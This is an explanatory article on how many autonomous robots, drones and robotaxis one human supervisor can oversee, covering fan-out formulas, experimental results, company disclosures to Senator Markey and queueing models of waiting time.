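# Human Supervision of Many Robots at Once: Limits, Delays and Meaningful Oversight

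## What does it mean for one person to supervise many robots?

In human supervision of many robots, one person is responsible for several machines that do most of their work unaided. The supervisor usually watches camera images, maps and status displays from a distance, and steps in when a robot meets something it cannot handle. Different industries call this person an operator, remote pilot or remote assistant. *Attune* (Zhou, Hong and Porfirio, 2026), a study of where supervisors look while they work, mentions fleets that make deliveries on college campuses and in hospitals, stock and sort goods in warehouses, and search for missing people. Robotaxis and delivery drones are supervised in the same way. Each extra robot divides the supervisor's attention further, so the robots may wait longer for help and the supervisor may know less about each of them.

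### From driving one robot to overseeing a group

Supervisors differ in how much of the robot's work they do themselves. Remote drivers do the most, controlling a vehicle's steering and speed from a distance. *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (Wolf, Krauss and colleagues, 2025), which collects the tasks of a control centre from earlier research, describes remote driving as a closed loop in which the driver has to watch the vehicle's surroundings continuously and respond in real time. A remote driver can therefore handle only one vehicle at a time.

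Robotaxi companies use remote driving sparingly or not at all. In February and March 2026, seven American developers of driverless vehicles, including Aurora (2026), answered questions from US Senator Edward Markey about their remote staff. Only Tesla said that its staff may drive a car remotely. They can take over a robotaxi moving at 2 mph or less and drive it at up to 10 mph, but only after every other remedy has failed. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has a tool that comes close to remote driving. A specially trained agent can use it to prompt a stopped car to creep out of a fast traffic lane at 2 mph, though by February 2026 no one had used it outside training.

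Remote assistance requires less of the supervisor, who supplies information or advice while the vehicle continues to drive itself. For instance, a Motional robotaxi that meets unusual traffic controls at a pick-up point stops and sends the control centre a proposed plan. The agent approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get round a blockage, and the car's software carries out the manoeuvre only if its sensors show that the way is clear. All seven companies told Senator Edward J. Markey that their software would reject dangerous advice. However, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, his office's report on the inquiry, cites federal investigators' finding that a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information.

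Wolf and colleagues use the term remote intervention for a role between driving and advising, in which a person orders a vehicle to stop safely or releases it to carry on, without steering it. Such commands take little time, so someone watching a whole fleet could in principle give them. Wolf and colleagues doubt whether that person would know enough about the individual vehicle to command it well.

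At the far end, the supervisor looks after a group of robots. When Wing, Alphabet's drone-delivery company, opened its first remote operations centres, in Palo Alto and near Dallas, its pilots oversaw many simultaneous flights across entire service areas. Software planned each route, checked each aircraft's condition and flagged problems. Sidewalk delivery robots also have remote staff. According to Zhou and colleagues, the usual interface for watching several robots shows their camera feeds side by side.

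A supervisor may have to move along this range within a minute. Flytrex, which also delivers by drone around Dallas, trains its pilots to take over a single aircraft if necessary, and a pilot who does so has less attention for the others. For this reason, Wolf and colleagues divide the control centre's work into two jobs. A fleet manager oversees all the vehicles and passes driving problems to a remote operator, who deals with one vehicle at a time. Wolf and colleagues cite an earlier argument that nobody can do both jobs at once, because working out one vehicle's situation takes too much mental effort. In a small fleet, the same person might still hold both jobs and switch between them.

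### Watching all the time or waiting for a request

A person can supervise a group of robots in two ways. Under continuous monitoring, the person watches the robots all the time and decides when to step in. Under supervision by exception, the person acts only when a robot or an alarm alerts them.

A Flytrex pilot works in the first mode. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a profile in MIT Technology Review, reports that he watches up to ten drones at his busiest. He once brought a drone back when the wind picked up seconds after take-off. Waymo uses the second mode, in which agents do not watch any particular car. When a car sends a request, the system matches it with a free agent qualified for that kind of problem, who afterwards returns to a common pool.

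A person who monitors robots continuously may still fail to notice a problem. Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016), in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, asked five experienced military drone operators to look after five simulated drones, comparing the readings from each with a paper list of healthy values. When a drone left its planned route, the operators took three minutes on average to notice. The researchers later added an alert for route deviations, and the average fell to five seconds, even though each operator then had between 10 and 20 drones.

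Supervision by exception has the opposite weakness, which is that a robot may not request help when it needs it. An alarm covers only the problems its designers thought to include. Porat and colleagues tested an intermediate display that had warnings for the drones' health readings but no alert yet for leaving the route. Operators using it caught most faults within about five seconds but still needed three minutes to spot a drone off course. Similarly, if a robotaxi's software misreads a street with full confidence, the car sends no request and nobody is watching. Waymo sets a low threshold for requests, so a car may request advice in an ambiguous situation even when it could confidently proceed. This helps only when the software detects the ambiguity.

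In practice, supervisors mix the two modes, and the mix can change with the number of robots. In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) had six experienced drone pilots run simulated building inspections with 5, 10 and 15 drones. The pilots intervened more with 5 drones, adjusting routes to finish faster, but with 15 they relied more on the automation and reacted to alerts.

### Situational awareness and workload

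Situational awareness is what a supervisor knows about the robots at a given moment. The standard definition has three levels: perceiving what matters in a situation, understanding what it means, and anticipating what comes next. For example, one supervisor might oversee four drones that are photographing the walls of an office block. The supervisor perceives that the third drone has stopped moving, and understands that it has lost its satellite position fix and is hovering until the signal returns. The supervisor then anticipates that the wind may carry it towards the wall, or that the fourth drone is about to enter the same dead spot.

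Xu and colleagues tested each level with a question. They paused the simulation, hid the display and asked each pilot how many drones had stopped working automatically, what had caused each stoppage, and how many more drones were likely to stop within the next minute. A pilot can get the first answer right and the others wrong, but the reverse is harder because nobody can explain a stoppage they have not seen. In one of the trials by Porat and colleagues, operators working alone faced the video feeds of four drones and felt lost. Some looked at three feeds or fewer and neglected the fourth drone altogether, so they lacked even the first level of awareness for it.

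Workload is the mental and physical demand of a task on the supervisor. Xu and colleagues measured it with the Bedford scale, a ten-point rating first developed for flight tests, in which pilots judge how much mental capacity they have to spare. The supervisor of the office-block inspection has plenty of spare capacity when all four drones are on schedule. If the supervisor has to fly the third drone by hand, that may use up nearly all of it, and their knowledge of the other three goes out of date. The FleetScape software therefore allows manual control of only one drone at a time, while the rest continue by themselves or hold position.

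A lighter workload does not always improve supervision. When Porat and colleagues gave two operators two drones to share, the pair found the mission so calm that it was boring. A single operator with both drones found it challenging but manageable, and missed hardly any more of the vehicles entering and leaving the guarded building. The single operator also made fewer duplicate reports of the same vehicle, because there was no colleague to coordinate with.

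### Response lag

The supervisor's awareness and workload both affect how long a robot in trouble has to wait. Response lag, the time from when a robot needs a human to when the human's answer takes effect, has seven parts.

1. The robot or the supervisor detects the problem. In the drone experiments this took five seconds with an alert for route deviations and three minutes without one.
2. The signal travels to the control centre. Office of Senator Edward J. Markey gives 300 milliseconds for Motional's vehicles, and a worst case of 500 milliseconds at May Mobility, another robotaxi company.
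3. The request waits its turn. The length of the wait depends on how many other robots need the same person at that moment.
4. The supervisor rebuilds an understanding of that particular robot. For a simple question a glance at the camera picture may do. Tracing a drone's fault to its source took the operators studied by Porat and colleagues 13 minutes on average, and less than five in most cases once they had graphs of how each reading had changed over time.
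5. The supervisor decides what to do.
6. The answer travels back, which takes 80 milliseconds at Motional.
7. The robot acts. This need not happen at once: Waymo cites a car that held off from a suggested path until a cyclist had gone by.

The parts of the delay range from milliseconds to minutes, so the length of one is a poor guide to the total. Companies tend to publish the signal times, which are the shortest. Waymo gave Markey a median one-way latency of about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad, and compared these with the blink of an eye. It described the average time from a car's request to the agent's answer only as "a matter of seconds". That average includes the agent's time to review the request and reply, but Waymo gave no worst case. Neither figure covers the time before the car sends its request, so neither would reflect a failure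 to ask.

How much the lag matters depends on what the robot does while it waits. Waymo's cars keep driving, and the company says they resolve the vast majority of their queries before an agent answers. Aurora's driverless trucks are designed to make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if nobody responds. In cases like these, a slow answer wastes time and perhaps blocks a lane. A drone drifting towards a wall needs a faster response.

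### Why organisations want it, and what a ratio leaves out

The main reason to have one person supervise many robots is to save labour. Porat and colleagues recount that when armed forces began using drones in the 1980s, commanders were content with the new capabilities the aircraft gave them. Once drones became routine, attention turned to how many people each one needed. Using fewer operators would reduce staff and training costs, and trained operators were in short supply. By 2005 the US Department of Defense was asking under what conditions one pilot might control several aircraft. The same reasoning applies to self-driving cars. A remote control centre is meant to replace the safety driver in each test vehicle, but it saves labour only if each remote operator can supervise more than one car.

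Training adds to the shortage of qualified people. Motional spends about 60 days preparing each remote agent, and according to Newsroom America, a Flytrex pilot needs a federal drone certificate and a course lasting several weeks. Danger is another reason to supervise from a distance, since robots can go where people should not. But companies want to give each supervisor several robots because of cost and the shortage of qualified people.

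Organisations and journalists often sum up supervision as a ratio, say one person to 40 robots. The ratio means little unless we know what the supervisor has to do. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly 1:43, but no agent watches 43 cars. The Flytrex pilot's ratio of 1:10 looks more cautious, but his job may well be harder because he has to keep all ten drones in view. To judge the load on Waymo's agents, an outsider would need to know how often the cars request help and how long each request takes. None of the seven companies would tell Senator Edward J. Markey's office how often their cars request help, and Waymo treats its operator-to-vehicle ratios as confidential.

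In experiments by Porat and colleagues, the number of drones one person could supervise varied widely with the task. Experienced operators could supervise about 15 drones when they only had to notice that something was wrong with one of them. When the display also encouraged them to find out why, they managed up to ten, because each diagnosis took time away from the other aircraft. The researchers then asked ten operators to direct the cameras of three drones at once to guard a building, follow a suspicious vehicle and scan a shoreline. Seven gave up before the end. With extra software tools and a simpler mission, a single operator could handle three drones but no more.

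These were small groups working in a simulator, and newer automation may raise all the figures, but the differences between them would still need explaining. Fan-out is researchers' term for the number of robots one person can manage at an acceptable level of performance, and these operators' fan-out differed for each job.

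## How many robots can one person manage?

Researchers usually estimate fan-out from how long a robot can work alone and how long it takes to help. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, describe a repeating cycle. The supervisor attends to a robot for its interaction time (IT), until it is performing well again. The robot then works alone for its neglect time (NT), until its performance is about to fall below an acceptable level. Meanwhile the supervisor can help other robots, as many as there are interactions that fit into the neglect time:

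FO = NT / IT + 1

FO is the fan-out, and the 1 stands for the original robot.

Suppose a warehouse robot can work alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help. In that time the supervisor can help nine other robots for a minute each before returning to the first, for a total, or fan-out, of 10 robots. If the robot can work alone for only four and a half minutes, the fan-out drops to 5.5, which means five robots with a little time to spare. It also drops to 5.5 if the robot still works alone for nine minutes but needs two minutes of help. An engineer can raise fan-out by building a robot that works alone for longer or by giving the supervisor controls that make helping quicker.

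Crandall and colleagues call the two times together a robot's neglect tolerance. To measure it, they had 40 students guide a simulated robot through mazes, and kept interrupting them with a second robot and arithmetic problems. They tested three kinds of control: steering with a joystick while the robot avoided obstacles, telling the robot what to do at the next junction, and giving it a series of waypoints to follow. After 30 seconds of neglect, a robot with waypoints was still progressing at about 40% of its capacity. Under the other two kinds of control, progress had stopped or nearly stopped. The joystick needed almost constant attention, so its fan-out was barely above one.

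Neglect tolerance measured in a simulator may not carry over to a real robot. Eight students drove a real robot around a condemned building, playing Tetris between instructions. When they used waypoints, the robot sometimes misplaced them because it did not know its own position precisely. Waypoints still made it more tolerant of neglect, but it reached a higher level of performance when students instructed it at each junction.

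### Counting the robots that are working

Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, found that neglect time is hard to measure. They first placed simulated robots at random in a maze and timed how long each ran before it reached its goal or got stuck. These times were too long because real users redirected a robot when they saw trouble ahead, rather than waiting for it to get stuck. Users also gave robots short, safe goals because they did not trust them with longer ones.

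Olsen and Wood therefore switched to activity time (AT), which runs from a user's command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command. Their version of the formula is:

FO = AT / IT

Activity time includes any part of the interaction during which the robot keeps working. A car, for example, moves while its driver steers. If a robot works throughout the interaction, its activity time is NT + IT and the two formulas give the same result. If it stands still while the supervisor helps it, activity time equals neglect time, and the warehouse example gives nine robots instead of ten, because only nine of the supervisor's ten robots are working at any moment.

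Olsen and Wood measured fan-out directly by giving each user 18 simulated robots, more than anyone could use, and counting how many were moving on average. The users had to find ten targets in a maze by dragging each robot's goal across a map. Some paid volunteers made little effort, so the researchers held races with cash prizes for groups of eight. All the robots had the same controls but differed in how they dealt with obstacles.

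| Robot | What it did alone | Fan-out, 35% obstacles | Fan-out, 22% obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Went straight towards its goal and stopped at the first obstacle | 1.46 | 1.84 |
| Bounce | Bounced off obstacles but got trapped in dead ends | 2.94 | 3.36 |
| Plan | Planned a route around the obstacles within its sensor range | 5.11 | 9.09 |

Fan-out rose when the robot was more capable or the maze was easier. Olsen and Wood could not observe interaction time, because users spend much of it thinking, so they calculated it by dividing activity time by fan-out. If their formula was right, robots with identical controls should have had the same interaction time. In the first race the values were 3.06, 2.77 and 2.88, which did not differ statistically. A smaller screen, which forced users to scroll, raised interaction times by 25% to 46% and cut the planning robot's fan-out from 5.11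 to 3.97.

The formula fitted less well when the researchers changed the robots' speed. As bouncing robots got faster, their fan-out fell from 4.44 to 1.62, as expected, but the calculated interaction time also fell, from 3.51 to 2.53. Olsen and Wood's explanation is that interaction time includes choosing which robot to help and recalling what it was doing, as well as solving the problem and entering a command. Choosing and recalling take longer with more robots. If so, an interaction time measured with one robot will be too short for a team, and the fan-out calculated from it will be too high.

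A different problem appeared in the early trials, when all the robots started in one corner of the maze. There was too little unexplored space nearby to keep them all busy, so fan-out was low even though users might have handled more robots. Olsen and Wood call this task saturation. When extra robots stop helping, the supervisor is not necessarily the cause.

### Adding the time robots spend waiting

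In the warehouse example, the supervisor arrives as soon as a robot needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added waiting time (WT) to the formula, for two reasons. The supervisor may be busy with another robot, so that requests form a queue, or may not have noticed that the robot needs anything. The corrected formula is:

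FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

If each warehouse robot waits an average of one minute before getting its minute of help, the fan-out falls from 10 to 9 / (1 + 1) + 1, or 5.5. Cummings and Mitchell offer the result as a more cautious upper limit, not an exact prediction.

In one experiment, 12 people, most of whom had military or flying experience, each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. The drones flew planned routes by themselves. The supervisor changed the plans when something unexpected happened and usually gave the orders to arm and fire. Each group of three people had different software to help them. The most basic version was a table of times, and the most advanced armed and fired the weapons automatically unless the supervisor vetoed it within 30 seconds.

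Counting waiting time lowered the estimated fan-out, the number of drones one person can manage, by 36% to 67% in the busier of two half-hour sessions, depending on the software. Most of the waiting occurred because the supervisor had not noticed that a drone needed attention. A drone might circle because its supervisor had forgotten to give the order to fire. These waits averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for waits in a queue. They made up 63% of all waiting in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one. The totals also include the time a drone waited while the supervisor worked on its problem.

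Even with the most advanced automation software, accounting for waiting time lowered the estimate of how many drones one person could manage by 36%. Another version of the software recommended schedule changes to avoid busy periods, but people using it focused so much on perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the drones.

These percentages are rough because only three people used each version. Cummings and Mitchell assumed that a supervisor had missed a problem whenever a drone needed attention and the person was doing nothing else, so they may have counted some silent thinking as inattention. Everyone supervised four drones, so the experiment could not test whether the lower estimates matched the number people could manage.

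Even without any waiting, a supervisor at full fan-out has no time to spare. Cummings and Mitchell cite earlier studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Each robot in the warehouse example takes a tenth of the supervisor's time, so a 70% ceiling would limit the supervisor to seven robots instead of ten.

### Predictions against results

Crandall and Cummings varied the size of the team in an experiment reported in *Developing Performance Metrics for the Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (2007) and analysed further in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (2007). Twelve people, ten of them students, directed teams of two, four, six or eight simulated robots in an unfamiliar maze. They had eight minutes to bring out as many objects as possible, and lost any robot still inside when time ran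 out. Everyone worked with all four team sizes and repeated two of them.

The robots were moderately autonomous. Each found its own way to a destination chosen by the supervisor, mapping the maze as it went and sharing the map with the others, then stopped until the supervisor chose another destination. To have a robot pick up an object, the supervisor had to find a city on a map of the United States, a task that stood in for identifying something in the robot's camera image. Indicators on the screen showed which robots needed attention.

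Teams of two robots collected just under eight objects on average. The total rose with team size up to six robots, then levelled off at about three more objects than teams of two collected. This gain somewhat understates the extra work, because larger teams fetched more objects from deep in the maze. But teams of six and eight lost more robots than the smaller teams. Teams of four to six robots scored best when each object added one point and each lost robot subtracted one. Crandall and Cummings note that the best size depends on how much a robot is worth compared with an object.

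The table gives the average times in seconds that they published, and the fan-out that each formula produces from them.

| Robots in team | Interaction time | Neglect time | Waiting time | Fan-out without waiting | Fan-out with waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.2 | 22.3 | 8.7 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 16.9 | 36.6 | 26.9 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 15.8 | 44.7 | 45.0 | 3.8 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 15.7 | 52.2 | 67.6 | 4.3 | 1.6 |

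The basic formula gives a different limit for each team size. A researcher who had tested only two robots would have put the limit at about two. The limit changes because neglect time more than doubled between the smallest team and the largest, although the robots were the same. People with two robots had time to interfere, and often redirected a robot before it had finished. People with eight left the robots alone and sent them on longer trips. Interaction time fell slightly, although Olsen and Wood expected it to rise in larger teams.

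In *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, Perkins (2025) argues that neglect time mixes up what the robot can do with how the person chooses to spend attention. His dissertation measures the two separately. The robot's capability sets an upper limit on fan-out, and the team gets closer to that limit when the supervisor's attention better matches that capability. Across three experiments, this model predicted fan-out more accurately than the older formulas, which tended to overestimate it.

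In the maze experiment, adding waiting time to the formula made its predictions steadier but much too low. They were all below two robots, although people did best with four to six. This is probably because the corrected formula counts a robot's wait as time taken from the supervisor. While a robot waits in a queue, the supervisor is helping another one, so the team still gets work done. In the largest teams, each robot waited about half the time, yet those teams collected far more than teams of two.

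Crandall and Cummings tried two other methods. Counting active robots, as Olsen and Wood had done, gave an estimate of about four robots for the eight-robot teams but fewer for smaller teams, since a team of two can never have more than two robots active. A method that also considered how well the robots performed gave five for the six-robot teams and three for the rest. No method consistently predicted the observed range. The researchers came closer to the actual scores when they simulated the whole mission 10,000 times, using the full spread of the measurements and people's habits in choosing which robot to help, though these predictions were less accurate for team sizes far from the one they had measured.

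### What the formulas assume

The calculations assume that no robot can do another's job or affect its performance. Crandall and colleagues dropped this assumption in an experiment with 24 people, each of whom guided three robots to a series of goals that any of the three could reach. In the most complicated mazes, people using the less capable robots finished sooner than predicted. They spread the robots out, waited for a goal to appear near one of them and ignored the others. Interchangeable robots can therefore raise the limit, though crowding among robots can lower it, as in Olsen and Wood's early trials.

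The formula also assumes that the robots are identical. For a mixed team, Crandall and colleagues replace it with a test of whether each robot can work alone for long enough for the supervisor to help all the others. Suppose one robot in the warehouse can last only two minutes alone. If every interaction takes a minute, the supervisor has time for just two other robots, even if those could last nine minutes. The test is stricter than necessary because it assumes that the supervisor visits each robot once per round. A supervisor who returned to the two-minute robot after every two visits to others could look after six of the nine-minute robots.

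An operator's average workload doesn't show how often several robots need help at once. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) reports how much help a single robot needed while practising four tasks largely by itself, and estimates that ten such robots would occupy one operator for 8.5% of the time on the easiest task to supervise and 30.8% on the most demanding. At those rates, an operator who was always busy could supervise about 117 robots on the easiest task or 32 on the most demanding. However, these figures put no limit on how many robots might need help at the same time or how long each would wait, and no one has tested the arrangement with more than one robot. If ten warehouse robots each needed a minute of help at the same time, the last would wait nine minutes. Queueing formulas account for such clusters of requests.

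Switching between robots also takes time. In Crandall and colleagues' trials, a robot's performance could keep falling after the supervisor returned to it, until the supervisor worked out what it was doing. The basic formula accounts for this delay only if the measured interaction time includes it. Crandall and Cummings included an estimate of the time people took to choose the next robot, about 1.7 seconds. The time people need to understand that robot's problem again is harder to measure separately. Cummings and Mitchell could tell from mouse movements which drone a person was working on, but not when the person had understood its situation. They left this time as an unmeasured part of interaction time.

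Finally, someone has to decide what counts as acceptable performance. A lower standard lets the supervisor leave each robot alone for longer, which can raise the fan-out without any change to the robots. Crandall and colleagues used average performance to set the standard, but suggested that some uses might require 90% confidence that a robot will not fail. Under that standard, a robot that usually runs well but occasionally fails early would need more frequent attention.

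The simulated building inspections by Xu and colleagues show how much the choice matters. The researchers used Olsen and Wood's formula to choose the fleet sizes. They estimated that each drone would need attention every 263 seconds, for about 25 seconds at a time, which gave a fan-out of 10.6. The results with 5, 10 and 15 drones supported different limits:

- Each drone inspected fewer points in the largest fleet, but the fleet as a whole still covered more, about 480 points compared with 380 for ten drones. There were only 532 points to inspect, so a still larger fleet would soon have run out of work.
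- The pilots' awareness of the drones' condition, scored from 0 to 1, had already dropped from 0.86 with five drones to 0.63 with ten.
- Most of the professional pilots considered five drones realistic for real flights. One said that ten would be pushing it and that he would fly 15 only in a simulator.

The estimate of 10.6 also included time for rerouting drones to spread them better over the buildings. Rerouting was the pilots' slowest task, at about 51 seconds, and was partly optional. A pilot who stops rerouting can look after more drones but has less control over how the drones do the job.

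### Why published limits differ so much

Published figures range from less than one robot per person to more than a hundred. The lowest is a fan-out of 0.89, for Olsen and Wood's fastest simple robots, which ran into obstacles so quickly that users could not keep even one moving all the time. In an interview for AIhub's *Engineering Out Loud* (2026), Julie Adams of Oregon State University describes research in which one person supervised more than 100 ground and aerial robots.

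Much of the difference comes from what the robots can do alone. Olsen and Wood's simple robot needed a new command at every obstacle, while Cummings and Mitchell's drones could fly an entire route. But the supervisor's task also matters. Porat and colleagues found that operators could watch about 15 drones but direct the cameras of only three. Better flying software would do little to close that gap, because the hard part was following several video feeds at once.

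Some of the numbers show only how many robots a person handled in an experiment, and the maximum may be higher. *How Many Robots Is Too Many?* (Rey-Becerra and Wischniewski, 2024) reviewed 35 non-military studies in which one person supervised several robots. The teams had up to 20 robots, but only about half the studies examined how the number of robots affected performance. Few looked for the point at which adding another robot stops helping. Those that did included Crandall and Cummings, who found that performance levelled off at six robots, and two studies of other robot teams, which put the fan-out at nine.

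A ratio can also leave out how people divide the work. In *HELP* (2026), a system for training robots, two people typically supervise twelve robots. One stays on the floor, watches the robots, resets them and picks out those that need help. The other takes remote control of those robots from a virtual-reality station. That is six robots per person, but one person could not necessarily do both jobs for six robots. The remote operator can concentrate on taking over partly because a colleague is watching.

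No single number could cover all these jobs. A company that wants a figure for its robots has to decide how well they must perform and how long they may safely wait, then measure the times with its own staff and tasks. Trials with one or two robots will not be enough if it plans to give each supervisor ten, because in Crandall and Cummings's experiment both the robots' waiting time and the way people used them changed as the number of robots grew.

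## Why do robots wait longer as each supervisor is given more of them?

A supervisor who has enough time for every robot on average can still receive three requests in the same minute, and then two robots have to wait. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, predicts how long they will wait. Engineers first used it to work out how many lines and operators a telephone exchange needed. When the theory is applied to robots, the supervisor is the server, like a clerk at a counter, and the requests are the customers.

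The calculation needs three quantities:

- The request rate is the number of requests that all the robots together send in an hour.
- The handling time is how long one request occupies the supervisor. Dividing an hour by the handling time gives the service rate, which is how many requests the supervisor could handle in an hour without a break.
- Utilisation is the share of the supervisor's time that requests take up. It equals the request rate divided by the service rate.

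### One supervisor, one queue

In the simplest model, requests arrive at random, independently of one another, and one supervisor answers them in order. Handling times vary at random too, with many short ones and a few long ones. The mean wait before the supervisor starts on a request is:

mean wait = utilisation / (service rate − request rate)

Suppose each robot requests help once an hour on average and each request takes two minutes, so the supervisor can handle 30 an hour. Ten robots send ten requests an hour, which gives a utilisation of one third. The mean wait is (1/3) / (30 − 10) of an hour, or one minute. The table shows results for more robots. Its last column uses a variant of the model in which robots stop while they wait.

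| Robots | Utilisation in the simplest model | Mean wait in the simplest model | Mean wait if stopped robots send no requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33% | 1 minute | 0.8 minutes |
| 20 | 67% | 4 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
| 27 | 90% | 18 minutes | 5.2 minutes |
| 30 | 100% | Grows without limit | 7.2 minutes |

In the simplest model, going from 10 robots to 20 adds three minutes to the wait, and going from 20 to 27 adds another 14. The wait grows faster and faster because a supervisor can only catch up in spare time, and each extra robot uses some of it. Suppose three requests arrive together, with six minutes of work in total. With 10 robots, the supervisor needs about nine minutes on average to clear them and whatever else arrives in the meantime. With 27 robots, the supervisor needs about an hour. With 30, the supervisor has no spare time, so the backlog keeps growing.

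Supervisors may reach their limit before the queue does. The 70% ceiling from the studies cited by Cummings and Mitchell would allow 21 robots in this example, with a mean wait of just under five minutes.

The simplest model overstates the wait for a small fleet because it assumes that requests arrive at the same rate however many robots are already waiting, when in fact a stopped robot sends no new requests. If five of the 27 robots are waiting for help, only the other 22 can send new requests. The last column of the table allows for this by assuming that each robot works for an hour on average after each intervention. The correction is small for ten robots but cuts the wait for 27 from 18 minutes to about five.

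The queue can no longer grow without limit, but overloading the supervisor still leaves more of the fleet idle. With 40 robots, each would spend about a quarter of its time stopped.

Some robots can also leave the queue. *Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction* (2018) models robots that may decline to wait after weighing the delay against the consequences of a possible failure if they carry on alone. Waymo's cars do something similar when they resolve a query before an agent answers. Each departure shortens the queue for the others, but a short average wait is then less reassuring, because some robots may have avoided the queue by taking a risk.

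### Sharing one queue among several supervisors

Suppose a company has ten supervisors with 20 robots each. If each supervisor has a separate queue, the mean wait is four minutes, as in the table. Some of that waiting is unnecessary, because one supervisor may be idle while a colleague has three robots in line. The company could instead use pooling, in which requests from all 200 robots go into one queue and whichever supervisor is free takes the next one.

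The mean wait now depends on the chance that every supervisor is busy when a request arrives. Call the number of supervisors N, and let A be the request rate divided by one supervisor's service rate, which is the average number of supervisors at work. The chance of having to wait, P, comes from the Erlang C formula, which call centres use to plan their staffing:

P = T / (1 + A + A²/2! + … + A^(N−1)/(N−1)! + T), where T = (A^N / N!) × N / (N − A)

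mean wait = P / (N × service rate − request rate)

With one supervisor, P equals the utilisation, so the result is the same as before. With ten supervisors and 200 robots, A is 6.67 and P is about 17%. The mean wait is 0.17 / (300 − 200) of an hour, or about six seconds instead of four minutes, even though each supervisor is still busy two thirds of the time. With 27 robots per supervisor, pooling cuts the mean wait from 18 minutes to about 80 seconds.

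The company could instead use the gain to save staff. Ten pooled supervisors could take on about 287 robots before the mean wait rose to four minutes again, but each supervisor would be busy 96% of the time, far above the 70% ceiling.

Pooling can also slow the handling of requests, because a supervisor who might receive one from any of 200 robots knows less about each robot and may need longer to understand its situation. If this added half a minute to every request, the mean wait would rise from six seconds to about 44. That is still much shorter than four minutes, so pooling would be worthwhile here. Specialisation also reduces the benefit of pooling. Waymo, for example, matches requests to qualified agents, which in effect divides a large pool into smaller ones.

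*Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (Goodall, 2024) uses the Erlang C formula to estimate that 19,072 remote operators working in shifts would be enough for the United States if every vehicle drove itself. The estimate assumes that a car needs help once in 397 hours of driving, for five minutes each time. About 12 million vehicles are on American roads at any moment, so there would be more than 600 moving cars for each operator, even counting operators who are off duty.

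Goodall's assumed request rate is probably much too low for today's robotaxis. It comes from Waymo's 2018 test reports in California, which counted disengagements, the occasions when a test car stopped driving itself. Waymo's cars now also send requests in situations they could handle alone. Waymo has one agent on duty for about every 43 cars, which suggests that its cars need attention far more often than Goodall assumed, or that the company keeps many more people in reserve.

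### When the robot cannot wait

A mean wait of six seconds may be fine for a delivery robot on a pavement but too long for a car joining a motorway. In *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic*, Hickert, Li and Wu (2021) calculated how many remote supervisors self-driving cars would need for such merges. In their model, a supervisor takes control whenever the merging car and another vehicle could both reach the merge point within a short time. They set this time at five to eight seconds, based on how long people had needed to take over a vehicle safely in at least one setting.

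If all the supervisors are busy, the car cannot join a queue and has to merge unsupervised. The share of requests that find nobody free is:

share unsupervised = (A^N / N!) / (1 + A + A²/2! + … + A^N / N!)

For the pool of ten supervisors and 200 robots, this formula gives 6.6%, or about one request in 15. The company would need 16 supervisors to bring the share below one in a thousand, and 23 to bring it below one in a million, the strictest standard Hickert and colleagues considered. With 23 supervisors, each would be busy only 29% of the time. A company that has to guarantee an immediate answer therefore pays people to be idle most of the day, and a high ratio of robots to people is much harder to justify.

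In the simplest version of the merging model, a larger share of self-driving cars required more supervisors, because more merges might need one. But when the cars on the main road told merging cars where they were going and slowed down to open gaps, the number of supervisors needed tended to fall as self-driving cars became more common. One slowing car can hold back the human-driven vehicles behind it, so fewer merges become dangerous. The calculation assumes free-flowing traffic on a single-lane ring road. Hickert and colleagues also point out that a human supervisor may still crash.

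### What long interventions do to everyone else

The two-minute handling time in these examples might suit a robot that needs advice, but remote driving can take longer. In an early test of off-road driving, interventions lasted 161 seconds on average (Scholtz, Antonishek and Young, 2003, *Evaluation of Operator Interventions in Autonomous Off-Road Driving*). Nickerson and Skiena used that figure to show how delays add up for one person supervising four vehicles (2005, *Attention and Communication*). If all four need help in turn, the last goes unmonitored for three interventions, or just over eight minutes.

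The effect on a busy queue is larger still. In the example with 20 robots, raising the handling time from 120 to 161 seconds increases the mean wait from four minutes to almost 23. The handling time grows by only a third, but utilisation rises from 67% to 89%, where waits grow steeply. With 23 robots and the longer handling time, the supervisor could not keep up. The figure of 161 seconds comes from a single study more than 20 years old, and better interfaces may have reduced it, but any intervention of that length would have the same effect.

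Even if the average handling time stays the same, an occasional very long intervention can hold up many robots. A more general version of the one-supervisor model, the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, takes account of how much handling times vary:

mean wait = request rate × mean of the squared handling times / (2 × (1 − utilisation))

Squaring gives the long interventions much more weight. Take 20 robots again, with an average handling time of two minutes:

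- If every request takes exactly two minutes, the mean wait is two minutes.
- If handling times vary as the simplest model assumes, it is four minutes.
- If 95% of requests take one minute and the other 5% take 21 minutes, it is 11.5 minutes.

The supervisor does the same amount of work in all three cases. In the third, several robots sometimes have to wait while the supervisor works on a 21-minute problem, even if they need only one minute of help. A company that reports only its average handling time leaves out much of what determines the wait.

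One remedy is to give long problems to someone else. Nickerson and Skiena suggest that a single supervisor could monitor many vehicles and pass each one that needs driving to the next available operator, while continuing to watch the rest. Wolf and colleagues divide the work between a fleet manager and a remote operator in the same way. A long intervention still occupies an operator, so the company has to count operators when it reports how many vehicles one person supervises.

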